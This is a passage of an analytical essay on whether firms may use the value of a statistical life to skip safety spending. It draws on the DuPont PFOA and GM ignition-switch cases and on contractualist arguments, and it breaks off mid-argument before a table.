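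Market power does not always distort quality. In *Does Monopoly Undersupply Product Quality?*, Lambertini (1998) models a market where buyers' tastes are spread evenly. When the monopolist prices some people out, it offers the same qualities as a planner acting for the public would, but sells half as many units. When everyone can afford to buy, it sells as many units as the planner would but lowers the quality, most of all in the cheapest versions, because making those worse means richer buyers will pay more for the good ones. A carmaker, for example, might fit a safety feature only to its expensive models, even though buyers of the basic model value it at more than it costs.

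### DuPont and the chemical PFOA

Several of these failures occurred together at DuPont, although the harm there came from emissions in making a product rather than from its use. A DuPont plant in West Virginia used the toxic chemical PFOA to make Teflon, and some of it reached the drinking water of people living nearby. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs a 1984 decision by executives who had just learned about the water and chose not to control the emissions. An incinerator would have cost $18.8 million over its life, in 1984 value. Shapira and Zingales put the harm to health at $369 million or more, using a VSL of $3.6 million in 1984 prices, so the public comparison strongly favoured the incinerator. DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion, but most of it in 2005 and 2017. Discounted at 9.8 percent a year, that was worth only about $100 million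 in 1984. The incinerator therefore made sense for shareholders only if the chance of having to pay was above $18.8 million ÷ $100 million, or about 19 percent. Shapira and Zingales believe the executives would have put it lower, because the case against DuPont depended on four unlikely events, including a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies taking the other side. Even if each event had a chance of one in two, all four together had a chance of about 6 percent. The 19 percent leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation, and the documents do not show what chance the executives had in mind. The study shows that polluting could have been profitable, but it does not show that anyone at DuPont did this calculation. As with the $20 fix in the car example, an honest use of the VSL could not have justified leaving out the incinerator.

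### Who keeps the saving

Many economists would dispute the premise that a firm keeps what it saves on safety. In a competitive market, a product's price settles at the cost of making one more unit, so a part that adds $50 to that cost adds $50 to the price. Viscusi states this for safety measures in general, and an encyclopedia entry at FindLaw, a legal reference site, makes the same point about liability costs. Leaving out the part therefore lowers the price by $50, so the buyers who bear the risk also keep the saving, as they could with the space heaters. Polinsky and Shavell similarly warn that making firms pay more to injured customers may not make customers richer, because firms can raise their prices to cover the payments.

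Market evidence gives this reply some support. Viscusi cites a study he wrote with Mark Dreyfus, which found that safer cars sell for more. Polinsky and Shavell note that Volvo can charge a premium, apparently because of its safety record. They also note that many people believe bottled water is safer than tap water, and that a year's supply cost over $400 in 2008, compared with 51 cents from the tap. But in all these cases buyers are paying for safety they can see, or think they can. The reply depends on how much of a saving reaches buyers who don't know that the manufacturer left something out, which these cases do not measure.

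When buyers don't know that a safety part has been left out, the price can fall only because costs have fallen, and there are reasons to expect it to fall by less than the full saving. The theory applies to the cost of each extra unit. A one-time expense such as redesigning a part or buying new tooling does not change that cost, so a firm that avoids the expense has no immediate reason to lower its price. If other carmakers still fit the $50 part, their costs keep the market price where it was, and the firm that left it out keeps the saving. Competition would bring the price down once the other carmakers left the part out too, but then every car would lack it.

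Market power reduces pass-through further. In Lambertini's model, a monopolist that prices some people out sets its price halfway between its unit cost and the most that the keenest buyer would pay, so half of any cost saving reaches the price. When the monopolist sells a single product and everyone buys it, the price is the most that the least keen buyer will pay, so a saving that buyers can't see doesn't lower it. Carmakers have rivals, so they probably pass on more of a saving than a monopolist would, but not necessarily all of it.

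How much of a part's cost a firm can pass on to buyers also affects whether it will fit a worthwhile part. The $20 fix saves the firm only $2.40 in payouts, so to avoid losing money the firm would have to recover at least $17.60, or 88 percent of the cost, through a higher price. That is hard if buyers do not know what they are paying for and a rival sells a similar car without the fix.

### Fifty dollars a car

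If the fix costs $50 a car, skipping it saves the firm $50 and leaves each buyer with a risk valued at $40. The buyer is better off only if the firm cuts the price by more than $40.

| Pass-through | Fall in price | Buyer's gain after the $40 risk | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 | $10 | $0 |
| 80% | $40 | $0 | $10 |
| 50% | $25 | −$15 | $25 |
| 0% | $0 | −$40 | $50 |

In every row the gains and losses add up to the $10 a car that the public comparison reports, whether the buyer ends up $10 better off or $40 worse off. (The firm's expected payouts would move $2.40 a car from the firm to the victims' families without changing the total.)

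Skipping the fix leaves buyers better off only if the price falls by more than $40, which here means the firm must pass on more than 80 percent of the saving. The required share is higher for cheaper fixes. For a fix that prevents the same four deaths, it is more than 40 percent if the fix costs $100 and more than 95 percent if it costs $42. A firm's case for skipping a measure is therefore weakest when the measure only just fails the public comparison, because almost the whole saving has to be passed on to make buyers better off. This does not settle whether owners may fairly keep any of the saving.

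A lower price doesn't compensate bystanders. If one of the four people killed is a pedestrian and the firm passes its full saving on to buyers, each buyer gets $50 in return for a risk worth $30, while pedestrians get nothing for bearing the remaining $10 million of risk.

The calculation also doesn't show who takes part in the decision. William May's *$s for Lives* (1982) uses Ford's fuel leakage table to examine how cost-benefit analysis by a profit-making firm differs from a government's. May's main concern is that, in the firm's case, neither the people at risk nor a government representative helps weigh the costs against the benefits. If a safety fix cost $50 a car, someone representing the buyers could accept every number in the firm's analysis and still ask how much the price would fall if the firm skipped the fix.

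## Defects found after the sale: the General Motors ignition switch

If a carmaker finds a defect in a car it sold three years ago and decides not to repair it, the owner gets none of the saving, because they have already paid for the car. A firm that leaves a safety part out of a new product can at least argue that buyers get some of the saving through a lower price. The owner of the defective car usually doesn't know about the defect either, so they can't ask for a repair or decide to stop driving it.

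A defender of the firm could answer that carmakers build the expected cost of recalls into the price of new cars. If they all skipped repairs that cost more than they were worth, new cars would be slightly cheaper, and buyers might prefer that. But buyers can choose such a policy only if they know about it. If they expect the maker to repair known defects, and pay a price that covers the expected cost, a maker that skips a repair keeps money that buyers paid for that repair.

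In 2005, General Motors engineers could have improved the ignition switch in future cars for about a dollar per car. The company could also have recalled the cars already on the road, at tens of dollars per car. It improved the switch in new cars in 2006 but did not begin the recall until 2014.

### A switch that turned too easily

GM fitted the switch to the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars. The key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, especially if the key ring was heavy or the road was rough (Fortune, 2015). The engine then shut off and the driver lost power steering and power brakes, which made a crash more likely. The airbags also might not inflate if the car crashed.

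GM's specification for the ignition switch called for a turning resistance of 20 newton-centimetres, give or take 5. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives on 1 April 2014, Representative DeGette said that the supplier, Delphi, had told GM in 2002 that the switches measured between 4 and 10. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM had hired to explain the delay, told the Senate that a single engineer approved the switch anyway (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

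Drivers complained as soon as the Cobalt went on sale in 2004. GM opened an engineering inquiry and closed it in early 2005 without acting. According to the closing note, which a congressman read aloud at the House hearing, a solution would take too long, the tooling and parts cost too much, and no available remedy would fully stop the key from turning. Later that year, GM's engineers debated a change to the switch by email. One email put the cost at 90 cents a car plus $400,000 for tooling, according to a Reuters report carried by Firstpost. In another, which PropertyCasualty360 (2014) describes, the writer argued that an offsetting saving of about ten cents did not justify the 90 cents.

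That is a purely private comparison, with no entry for injuries. The public comparison would have been easy. For a million cars, the change would have cost $900,000 + $400,000 = $1.3 million. At $9.1 million per death, the benefit would have matched the cost if the change prevented one death for every seven million cars. Even at the $200,000 per death in Ford's 1973 table, preventing seven deaths among the million cars would have been enough.

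In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the original switch approved a stronger one. The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), which draws on GM's engineering files, reports that the new switch had a stronger spring and a longer plunger and cost about as much as the change discussed in the 2005 emails. GM spent on new cars about what it had declined to spend the year before, but it did nothing for the cars it had already sold. The engineer also kept the old part number, and for years investigators who believed the switch had never changed could not explain why the accident record differed so much before and after model year 2008.

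### What the owners knew

In February 2005 GM sent its dealers a notice that the cars could stall because of the switch's low resistance, and asked them to tell customers to take unneeded items off their key chains. Valukas (2014) points out in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that the notice did not go to customers. A bulletin in December 2005 repeated the advice but left out the word "stall". The World Socialist Web Site (2014), a hostile source, reports that one employee told Valukas's team "stall" was a "hot" word because it suggested that GM should recall the cars. People kept buying the cars, more than 200,000 a year from 2005 to 2007. Most of the buyers knew nothing of the problem, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

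GM's warning to dealers did not reliably protect drivers. A Georgia congressman told the House hearing about Brooke Melton, a nurse who took her 2005 Cobalt to a dealer in March 2010 because the engine had shut off while she was driving. The mechanic cleaned the fuel line and gave the car back. She died in a crash the next day, her 29th birthday. An engineer working for her family's lawyer later took apart an old switch and a new one and found the change that GM's investigators had missed. GM took another ten months to begin the recall.

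GM could have cheaply written to every owner, advising them to keep nothing but the key on the ring. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, testified that the company's own tests showed the cars were safe to drive that way. Assuming a dollar a letter, writing to 1.8 million owners would have cost $1.8 million, a fifth of the VSL for a single death. Whatever the repair cost, it is hard to see how an honest comparison of costs and benefits could have favoured not telling owners.

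### What a recall would have been worth

The repair itself cost more. A congressman asked Barra what a recall would have cost in 2007, and she put it at "something less than a hundred million" dollars for about 1.8 million cars, or at most $56 a car. Little of that would have been for parts, since DeGette cited a document that priced the new switch at 57 cents. CBS News noted that this price left out the labour of installing it.

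The $100 million is Barra's estimate, made in 2014, of what a recall would have cost in 2007. Viscusi treats it as an estimate that GM made in 2007, and infers that the company considered a recall then and turned it down. The transcript does not support this, because nothing in Barra's answer shows that anyone at GM had estimated the cost of a recall at the time. The figure is still useful for testing whether a recall in 2007 would have been worth its cost.

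Viscusi multiplies the 13 deaths that GM attributed to the switch in 2014 by $9.1 million, the Department of Transportation's VSL at the time, and gets $118 million, more than the cost of the recall. He repeats the calculation with 50 deaths, the number that GM's compensation fund had accepted by January 2015. The fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to CNN (2015). It paid fewer than 10 percent of the 4,343 claims it received, according to Claims Journal's *GM Issued Less Than $600M in Settlements for Defective Ignition Switch Suits* (2015). An administrator's decision to pay a claim is not a court finding that the switch caused the crash, and GM had acknowledged only 15 deaths as of September 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

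| Deaths | Value at $9.1 million each | Value at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | $118 million | $39 million |
| 50 | $455 million | $150 million |
| 124 | $1,128 million | $372 million |

The last column matters because the official figure was lower than $9.1 million when GM's engineers were debating the switch. According to a Cato Institute review of one of Viscusi's books, the Department of Transportation was using $3 million in 2005. At that value, preventing 13 deaths would not justify a $100 million recall, which would need to prevent 34 to break even. Economists' estimates were already higher, at about $7 million in 2000 dollars, but even that values the 13 deaths at roughly $110 million in 2007 prices, barely more than the recall. A firm that faithfully used the government's number could have defended leaving the cars unrepaired.

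As Viscusi acknowledges, all of these sums use death counts made afterwards. A recall in 2007 could not have saved anyone who had already died, and the House committee discussed one fatal Cobalt crash from the summer of 2005 in which the airbag failed to inflate. If each death is valued at $9.1 million, the recall has to prevent 11 deaths to justify its $100 million cost. On GM's low count of 13 deaths, it is justified only if no more than two of those people died before the repair or in cars whose owners ignored the recall notice. But the sum leaves out every injury, and GM's count excludes Melton because another car hit hers from the side. With 50 deaths or more, the recall is easily justified.

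We now know that the Cobalt's airbags failed when the key turned, but Valukas found that the GM engineers investigating the car in 2004 and 2005 did not understand this. Even with the right VSL, they would have multiplied it by far too few deaths. Others had worked out the connection by 2007, including a Wisconsin state trooper who sent GM a report on a fatal crash that year. There is no evidence that anybody at the company read it.

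Viscusi looked for a GM analysis that put a value on the deaths and found none, and he notes that Valukas's 315-page report does not mention one. The ignition switch is therefore not a case of a firm using the VSL to excuse itself. It shows how little protection owners have when a firm counts only its own costs, and how much the official figure would have had to account for correctly to help them.

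The fine for staying silent was too small to change a firm's comparison of its own costs. NHTSA (2014) fined GM $35 million for failing to report the defect within five working days, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty* confirms that this was the most the agency could seek. The fine was about a third of the cost of the recall, or $282,000 for each of the 124 deaths. By Viscusi's method, the right penalty for even 13 deaths was $1.18 billion if GM had a one in ten chance of being caught.

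GM eventually paid on that scale. The compensation fund cost it $594.5 million, with at least $1 million for each death. In 2015 it gave up another $900 million under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted hiding the defect from NHTSA and misleading consumers. According to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, the admission covers the period from the spring of 2012, not the seven years that Viscusi describes. The two sums come to about $1.5 billion, fifteen times the cost of an early recall. Before any discounting for the delay, skipping the recall made sense for shareholders only if the chance of paying that much was below about 7 percent.

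### Losing safety already paid for

Viscusi's recall calculation uses the same value for a death caused by a defect as for a death that a new safety feature would prevent. Later in the same article, he asks whether that is right. Suppose a buyer with a VSL of $9.1 million can pay $100 extra for a car that lowers the risk of death by 1 in 100,000. The reduction is worth $9.1 million ÷ 100,000 = $91 to the buyer, who sensibly chooses the cheaper car. Now suppose the buyer's present car has a defect that raises the risk by the same 1 in 100,000. The loss is again $91. If the repair costs $100, may the company leave the defect unrepaired?

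One difference is that the buyer who turned down the safer car still has the $100, while the owner of the defective car has received nothing and is $91 worse off. A firm that believed $91 was the owner's true loss could write to each owner, describe the defect and offer $91 instead of the repair. It would still save $9 a car. Many owners would probably refuse, which is a reason to doubt that $91 measures their loss.

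Surveys show the same pattern. In one that Viscusi helped to run, shoppers would pay an extra $1.04 a bottle for an insecticide that reduced the risk of injury by 5 in 10,000. When the researchers asked what discount would make up for an equal increase in risk, almost everyone refused to buy the product. When they cut the increase to 1 in 10,000, 77 percent still refused, and the rest wanted $2.86 off. Per unit of risk, that discount is almost 14 times what shoppers would pay for the reduction, not counting those who refused. For environmental goods, the amount people would accept to give something up averages more than seven times what they would pay to get it.

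Economic theory predicts almost no gap for risks this small, and Viscusi is unsure how to interpret the one observed. He sees no reason to value defects more highly if people are just exaggerating new risks, but he does see one if losing something they had is a real further harm. He would use the ordinary VSL until someone shows that the gap is rational, though he allows that this figure may be a minimum when setting penalties for defects.

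The reason to treat shoppers and owners differently may lie in what each is entitled to, rather than in psychology. A shopper has no claim to a safety feature they have not bought, so it is reasonable to ask what they would pay for it. An owner has already bought a working ignition switch, so the proper question is how much they would take to give it up, even if the two amounts turned out to be equal.

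Viscusi's other reasons do not depend on how people feel about losses. People who worry little about danger tend to choose riskier jobs and cheaper cars, but a hidden defect endangers cautious and careless owners alike. Some estimates put the VSL of the most cautious workers at $20 million or more. An owner with a VSL of $20 million would value the 1 in 100,000 risk of death at $200, so a payment of $91 would leave them $109 short. Learning of one defect may also make owners wonder what else is wrong with the car, and those who never learn of it cannot take precautions.

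### The forbidden words

In a confidential memo that NHTSA attached to its settlement with GM, the company told its staff to keep "judgment words" out of reports and presentations. These included "defect", "dangerous", "problem", "serious" and "safety", as well as "deathtrap", "powder keg" and "you're toast". In another memo, GM discouraged employees who drove company cars from writing comments such as "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen". GM officials classified the switch as a matter of customer convenience.

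In meetings, the "GM nod" was when everyone agreed that action was needed but did not intend to take it. The "GM salute" was when people crossed their arms and pointed at their neighbours to show that the responsibility belonged to someone else.

Viscusi hypothesizes that jury verdicts taught GM to behave this way. Besides the Malibu verdict, a Georgia jury that had seen Ivey's fuel-fire analysis awarded $101 million in punitive damages over a death in a GM pickup, and the jurors kept repeating that the company "knew". An Alabama jury awarded $100 million over a door latch after learning that GM had estimated the repair would cost $916 million. If written risk analyses lead to verdicts like these, a company may well stop writing them, so Viscusi wants the law to protect such analyses. He concedes that nobody has established that the verdicts caused GM's behavior.

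Fear of juries explains GM's choice of words better than it explains the delay. A company that feared juries so much would be unlikely to let its engineers write that a repair cost too much, yet GM's engineers did so repeatedly. The employee who avoided the word "stall" was worried about prompting a recall, not about a trial. By 2011 GM's outside lawyers had warned of punitive damages over the switch, but Valukas found that even this did not make GM act urgently. Other explanations don't involve juries. In the Los Angeles Times' *Senators attack culture of GM* (2014), a former employee of a GM supplier blamed a culture that fretted over every fraction of a penny. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell points to overlapping committees, none of which had to make sure that anything got done.

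Valukas wrote that the engineers weighed costs because they did not think they were dealing with a safety defect, and that cost would have been "immaterial" had they classified it as one. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* finds this explanation too generous, since stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls and GM had lost a court case in 1976 over whether it was a safety defect. Barra told Congress in 2014 that once GM knows of a defect, it does not look at the cost. Such a rule makes a great deal depend on the label, because calling the switch a safety problem committed GM to a repair at any price. Employees in a company that watched every cent could still ask whether 90 cents was too much if they called the problem an inconvenience instead.

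## Who gains, who bears the risk and who agreed to it

The $50 fix can show what might be wrong with an honest calculation that favours the firm, since even at the right VSL the fix costs $10 a car more than the protection is worth. The GM case can't be used for this, because by almost any honest calculation GM should have replaced its ignition switches years earlier.

### The same total, divided differently

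Leaving out the fix adds $10 a car to the total, however the firm and its buyers divide the money. This is true even if the part prevents brake failure and the four people who die without it are all pedestrians. The firm can then give its customers the whole $50, while people who never bought the car bear the risk.

| What the firm does (amounts per car) | Buyers | Bystanders | Owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
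| Tells buyers and cuts the price by $50 | +$10 | $0 | $0 | +$10 |
| Says nothing and keeps the price | −$40 | $0 | +$50 | +$10 |
| Cuts the price by $50, pedestrians at risk | +$50 | −$40 | $0 | +$10 |
| Keeps the price, pedestrians at risk | $0 | −$40 | +$50 | +$10 |

Cost-benefit analysis uses only the last column, so all four decisions pass. An agency could accept that, because the compensation test requires only that the winners could repay the losers. But the firm would find some of these decisions much harder to defend to the people they affect. It can tell a buyer who knew about the part and got $50 off that they came out ahead, but it can tell one who paid full price only that somebody else gained more than the buyer lost.

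*The value of a statistical life* (Sunstein, 2013) uses the term "Easy Cases" for those in which the people a rule protects must also pay for it. Forcing people to buy protection they think is not worth the money hardly helps them, so concern for their welfare and respect for their choices both favour using their own willingness to pay. A firm that skips safety spending is in much the same position if it tells buyers and cuts the price, because its customers get the money and know what they gave up for it.

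However, suppose the firm cuts the price by $50 without telling buyers that the part is missing. The average buyer still gains $10, but a cautious one who values the protection at $80 unknowingly loses $30. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) raises this problem for any single threshold of acceptable risk, since people who dislike risk more than most could reasonably reject it. It proposes permitting only risks below the population's average preference, which still leaves the most cautious people with more risk than they would accept. A firm that tells its customers doesn't need to rely on an average, because the cautious ones can buy a different car.

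If the firm tells buyers about the missing part and tries to keep the old price, anyone who still pays it has little reason to complain. But most buyers would want at least $40 off, since the car is worth that much less to them, and the price would probably settle $40 to $50 lower. The owners would then keep at most $10 a car, which is all that leaving out the part adds, so they can keep the full $50 only if the firm doesn't tell buyers.

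### Nobody to speak for the buyer

When May objected in 1982 that nobody at risk has a part in a firm's decision, the literature on cost-benefit analysis dealt mostly with public decisions and with decisions that individuals make for themselves. Someone deciding whether to buy a smoke detector both pays for it and gets the protection. An agency decides for other people, but it is supposed to represent them. A firm also decides for other people, but it does not represent them, and it keeps the money if it decides against the safety spending.

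May also objects that the method is imprecise, because analysts have to make assumptions about things that are hard to quantify. This matters more when nobody representing the people at risk checks those assumptions. The $50 fix fails the cost-benefit test if it prevents four deaths, breaks even at five and passes at six. An engineer working from a few crash tests could defend any of those numbers, and the firm has an incentive to prefer four because skipping the fix saves it $50 million.

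A firm can say that regulators represent its customers only for the safety measures those regulators have considered, and they can't weigh a part they have never heard of. May does not want firms to give up the VSL, and ends with several procedures for monitoring how they use it. His argument therefore supports a narrower claim than a ban, namely that a firm should not be the only judge of a calculation that puts its customers at risk for its own profit.

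### Waisman on buyers and bystanders

In a 2018 article, Waisman defended using the VSL for the risks of consumer products on grounds of personal autonomy, though he would not use it for pollution. His example is drinking water with a trace of arsenic, which carries a risk of death of about 1 in 100,000. Nobody can remove this risk entirely, and a customer could rationally accept it in return for a reliable supply. On this view, a critic of firms cannot object to the VSL itself. If buyers understand a small risk and would rather have the money, the VSL is a reasonable estimate of the point at which they would stop paying for more safety.

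Waisman defends the VSL here only on grounds of autonomy, because he doubts that it measures well-being correctly. When 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk, he says, the exposure makes all of them worse off, and the $100 that each would pay to avoid it measures this loss. One of them is then expected to die, and he counts that death as a further loss, which the combined $10 million leaves out. The philosopher John Broome made a similar criticism in 1978. The obvious reply is that people offer the $100 because they might be the one who dies, so adding the death counts it twice. That reply seems right for people who understand the risk, and it would support the VSL on grounds of well-being too. But it doesn't help a firm that keeps the saving, since it concerns only the size of the total loss.

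The autonomy argument does not help that firm either. An agency that sets a rule for people who know little about a danger can claim to choose what they would choose if they were informed and had to pay. A firm can claim this only if it gives them the same choice. At a VSL of $10 million, buyers would turn down the part if it cost them $50, but this does not mean they would give it up without getting anything in return.

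Firms also often point out how much their customers gain from the product. Waisman's test for a precaution rules out this reply. He argues that leaving out a precaution should be judged by whether the people at risk benefit from the money saved. A car gets its owner to work with or without the $50 part, so the usefulness of cars justifies selling them but not leaving out the part. Waisman is writing about power plants, but his argument also applies to products.

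For people who gain nothing, Waisman starts from a moral constraint against exposing others to a risk of harm. Some duties not to cause death may apply no matter who benefits, but this constraint is easier to override when the person at risk also benefits. A large enough gain to others can override it too. Waisman would probably let a vaccine maker impose a 1 in 100,000 risk on 100,000 people, with one expected death, to save 1,000 lives. He would not let power plants save electricity customers $12 million by imposing the same risk on 100,000 people who fish downstream, because he thinks the net gain of $2 million is too small to justify the expected death. In the pedestrian version of the $50 fix, skipping the fix has a net gain of $10 million for four deaths, or $2.5 million per death, so he would presumably reject that as well.

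The firm might answer that most pedestrians also drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson justifies the risks of driving as an exchange in which people accept the danger from each other's cars. Waisman replies that a firm usually can't appeal to such an exchange, because the people near a power plant don't have one of their own. Cars are a mixed case, because some pedestrians own the same model and may have paid $50 less for it, while others, such as children walking to school, have received no discount.

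Waisman does not say how large a gain would be enough, so his constraint gives a firm no cut-off. For pollution, he prefers a feasibility standard, which means reducing a risk as far as possible without threatening the industry's survival. His earlier article, *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual* (2014), describes how the US workplace safety agency applies this standard. The agency generally treats a measure as feasible if it costs less than 1 percent of an industry's revenue, and in at least one rule it also looked for a cost below 10 percent of profits. For a carmaker that earns $2,000 on each car, the $50 fix costs 2.5 percent of profits and is easily feasible. But a $190 fix would also be feasible, although it would cost $47.5 million for each death prevented, and a car has room for many such fixes. The standard protects bystanders well when a firm has neglected one part, but it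 is much less useful when the firm must choose among a hundred possible fixes.

### What a wage for risky work shows

If the firm says its buyers would have turned the safety part down, its evidence is mostly the pay other people accepted for dangerous work. *Mismeasuring the value of statistical life* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2009) examines the justification for using such evidence, which is that the VSL measures people's preferences about risk and so lets a government decide as they would have.

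The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people take dangerous jobs for reasons that have little to do with pricing their lives. They may have few other offers, a family to support, or a poor idea of the danger. A miner who goes underground for an extra $910 a year may be showing how much his children matter to him. Waisman similarly doubts that an unemployed worker freely assumes the risk when she takes a hazardous factory job for fear of not meeting her family's basic needs.

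Economists can reply that the VSL is only a rate of exchange between money and risk, and that being short of money affects that rate. That is fair, but it implies that the rate would be different if the workers had better choices. They would presumably demand more pay for the same risk, so Anderson's doubt supports using a higher figure more clearly than it supports using none. If the VSL were a quarter higher, at $12.5 million, preventing the four deaths would be worth $50 million and the fix would break even.

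Anderson's doubt matters more when a firm applies the workplace figure to a car. The miner may have had few choices, but he was paid the $910, while someone who buys a car with a missing safety part and no discount gets nothing and never has the chance to ask for more. Evidence of what people accept as payment for a risk is weak support for exposing other people to a similar risk without paying them.

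### One customer against one shareholder

Contractualism is the moral theory that an act is permissible only if one could justify the principle behind it to each person it affects. T. M. Scanlon introduced it in 1982. To choose between competing principles, one finds the strongest complaint that any one person has against each principle, without adding different people's complaints together. One then adopts the principle whose strongest complaint is weakest.

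Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing a man called Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing him is wrong because his complaint, that he would die, is stronger than any other individual's complaint of slight discomfort. The ban on adding up different people's complaints reflects the conviction, as Suikkanen puts it in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, that morality should protect individuals from being sacrificed for the general good.

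Waisman applies the test to safety spending with an invented example. A city of five million people is building a bridge and could put up netting to catch workers who fall. The netting costs $10 million, or $2 per resident. It would cut the risk of death for each of 2,000 workers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and so save one life. Waisman uses a VSL of $5 million, so by that measure the netting costs twice what it is worth. But the reduction in risk is worth $2,500 to each worker ($5 million ÷ 2,000), while each resident would pay $2. He concludes that the city should put up the netting.

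Two principles could govern the $50 fix. The first lets a firm leave out any part that fails the public comparison and keep the saving. The second requires the firm to fit the part without raising its price. Under the first, a customer bears a 1 in 250,000 risk of death, valued at $40. Under the second, the shareholders lose $50 million in total, or $10 each if there are five million of them with equal holdings. Because $10 is less than $40, the customer has the stronger complaint, and the firm should fit the part.

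Whether that result favors the critics of firms, as it seems to, depends on how many shareholders there are. If there are only 100,000, each loses $500 and the customer's complaint is weaker than theirs. If one family owns the firm, the family loses $50 million. Surely a customer's claim to a safe car can't depend on whether the maker has sold its shares to the public. Measuring losses by their effect on people's lives instead of in dollars helps a little with the family, which can spare a lot of money, but not much with 100,000 ordinary savers who would each miss $500.

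The test can also require a firm to spend too much. If the firm has five million shareholders, the part's $40 benefit to a customer exceeds each shareholder's loss until the part costs $200 million in total, or $200 a car. The firm could therefore have to spend almost $200 a car on the part, even though the customer would rather have $41 in cash.

Under a third principle, a firm may leave the part out if it tells buyers and cuts the price by more than the protection is worth to them. With a cut of $45, the average customer is $5 better off than if the firm had fitted the part at the old price, and the owners are $5 better off per car. Neither has a reason to prefer fitting the part, however many shareholders there are. The owners would still rather say nothing and keep the whole $50. If the test compares only dollars, a family that stands to lose $45 million by telling buyers and cutting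 the price still has a bigger complaint than a customer who stands to lose $45 if the family says nothing.

Contractualists can compare more than dollars. Endörfer cites the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who allows people to object to what a principle permits, regardless of how it affects them. A customer can object to any principle that lets a firm raise their risk of death for its own profit and hide that from them. Shareholders have no comparable objection to openness, because they have no claim to profits that depend on the customer's ignorance. This argument applies to family firms as well as public companies, but it depends on the firm hiding the risk and very little on the $40.

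Comparing individuals gives a worse result for bystanders. Suppose ten million pedestrians share the risk of the four deaths, and a $5 part in each car would prevent them. The part would remove $40 million worth of risk for $5 million. But each pedestrian's share of the risk is worth only $4, and each buyer would pay $5, so the buyer has the stronger complaint and the firm may leave the part out. That result is unacceptable. Waisman himself doubts that the comparison should limit what a firm owes to people who get nothing from its product, and he accepts that adding up costs and benefits has some place in judging risks. At most, then, contractualism adds a requirement to the public comparison but cannot replace it.

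### If complaints count after the harm

The customer's complaint came to $40 because it was judged before the harm, when every buyer faced the same small chance of dying. Contractualists call this the ex ante view. The ex post view is based on the complaint somebody will have once the expected harm has happened.

Endörfer explains the difference with air travel. Occasionally a piece falls off an aeroplane and badly injures someone on the ground. Before the accident, each person under a flight path can complain only of a remote risk, which weighs less than a would-be passenger's complaint about having to give up flying. Afterwards, the injured person's complaint outweighs any one passenger's. On Endörfer's account, a harm is foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it, even if nobody can name the victim in advance. With four expected deaths, the chance that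 at least one person dies for lack of the $50 part is about 98 percent.

On the ex post view, a death is weighed against a shareholder's loss of $10 or $500, so the firm must fit the part, even if it costs $5,000 a car. The philosopher Aaron James objects that, on this view, "complaints of death will always carry the day". The view would rule out most useful activities that foreseeably kill someone, including selling cars, and would stop governments from using the VSL too. The argument that firms should not use the VSL to skip safety spending does not depend on a view this strong.

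The ex post view also removes the difference between the firm that cuts its price and the firm that keeps the money. A driver who dies in a discounted car loses as much as one who dies in a full-price car. The $50 discount hardly matters by then, though one could still say that the first driver accepted the risk. The argument about who gets the saving only makes sense if complaints are assessed before the harm happens.

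If a complaint is worth only the harm discounted by its unlikelihood, so is the compensation for it, an uncomfortable consequence that Endörfer calls the callousness objection. A buyer who got $50 off for a $40 risk would already have been more than compensated, and the firm would owe nothing further if the buyer lost an arm because of the missing part. Endörfer thinks that people who suffer the foreseeable harms of a useful activity should be compensated for the harm itself. Kumar would permit air travel on condition that airlines take due care and that anyone injured has a claim to compensation. Another philosopher, Yunmeng Cai, would require a guarantee of compensation that reasonably reduces the victim's harm. The carmaker in the example has a 30 percent chance of paying $2 million for each death, which is far from a guarantee, and no payment reaches the person who died. A firm that took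 these views seriously could not fight the family's claim on the grounds that the buyer got a fair price.

### Profits as welfare

The most natural objection is that shareholders' gains count too. Many shareholders are pensioners, and a dollar does a pensioner as much good as it does a car buyer. In setting out the view that only overall well-being counts, Waisman includes profits among the benefits of running a power plant.

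The reply is correct, but it justifies the wrong step of the silent firm's decision, which can be split into two. In the first step, the firm leaves out the part and lowers the price by $50, which makes buyers $10 better off. In the second, it puts the price back up, which moves $50 from buyers to shareholders and adds nothing to the total. The welfare of shareholders is as good a reason as anyone else's for the first step, but it is a reason for the second only if shareholders need the money more than buyers do.

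Barbara Fried, a law professor whom Waisman is answering, argues that nobody can manage risk without letting small benefits to many people outweigh a risk of serious harm to a few. Otherwise, she says, we would have to give up most of the useful things that sometimes kill people. The trouble with the family firm and the $5 part suggests that she is largely right. But the small gains add up to the same total whether or not the firm tells buyers about the risk, so someone who cares only about the total has no argument for keeping it from them.

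If the firm never promised the $50 part, it has a better defence than either of these, which is that buyers got the car they agreed to buy and lost nothing that was theirs. Carmakers also save money on paint and carpets, and nobody expects a refund. This may well be a good defence when buyers know roughly how safe the car is, but it is a poor one when they assumed that the maker had fixed the dangers it knew about. The defence depends on what buyers understood and agreed to, not on the VSL.

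### Weights and taxes

Another way to deal with the distribution is to use distributionally weighted cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies each person's gain or loss by a weight before adding them up. Matthew Adler, a law professor at Duke University, has written about such weights for years, and he returned to the ethics of valuing risk in a 2025 book, *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*. Waisman reports that Adler rejects the idea that money is the correct measure of a person's well-being. If a dollar adds more to a poor person's well-being than to a rich person's, the option with the largest total in dollars may not do people the most good.

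A simple choice is to make the weight inversely proportional to income. Suppose the buyers earn $60,000 a year and the shareholders $120,000. If a buyer's dollar counts as one, a shareholder's counts as half, and the silent firm's decision changes from a gain to a loss:

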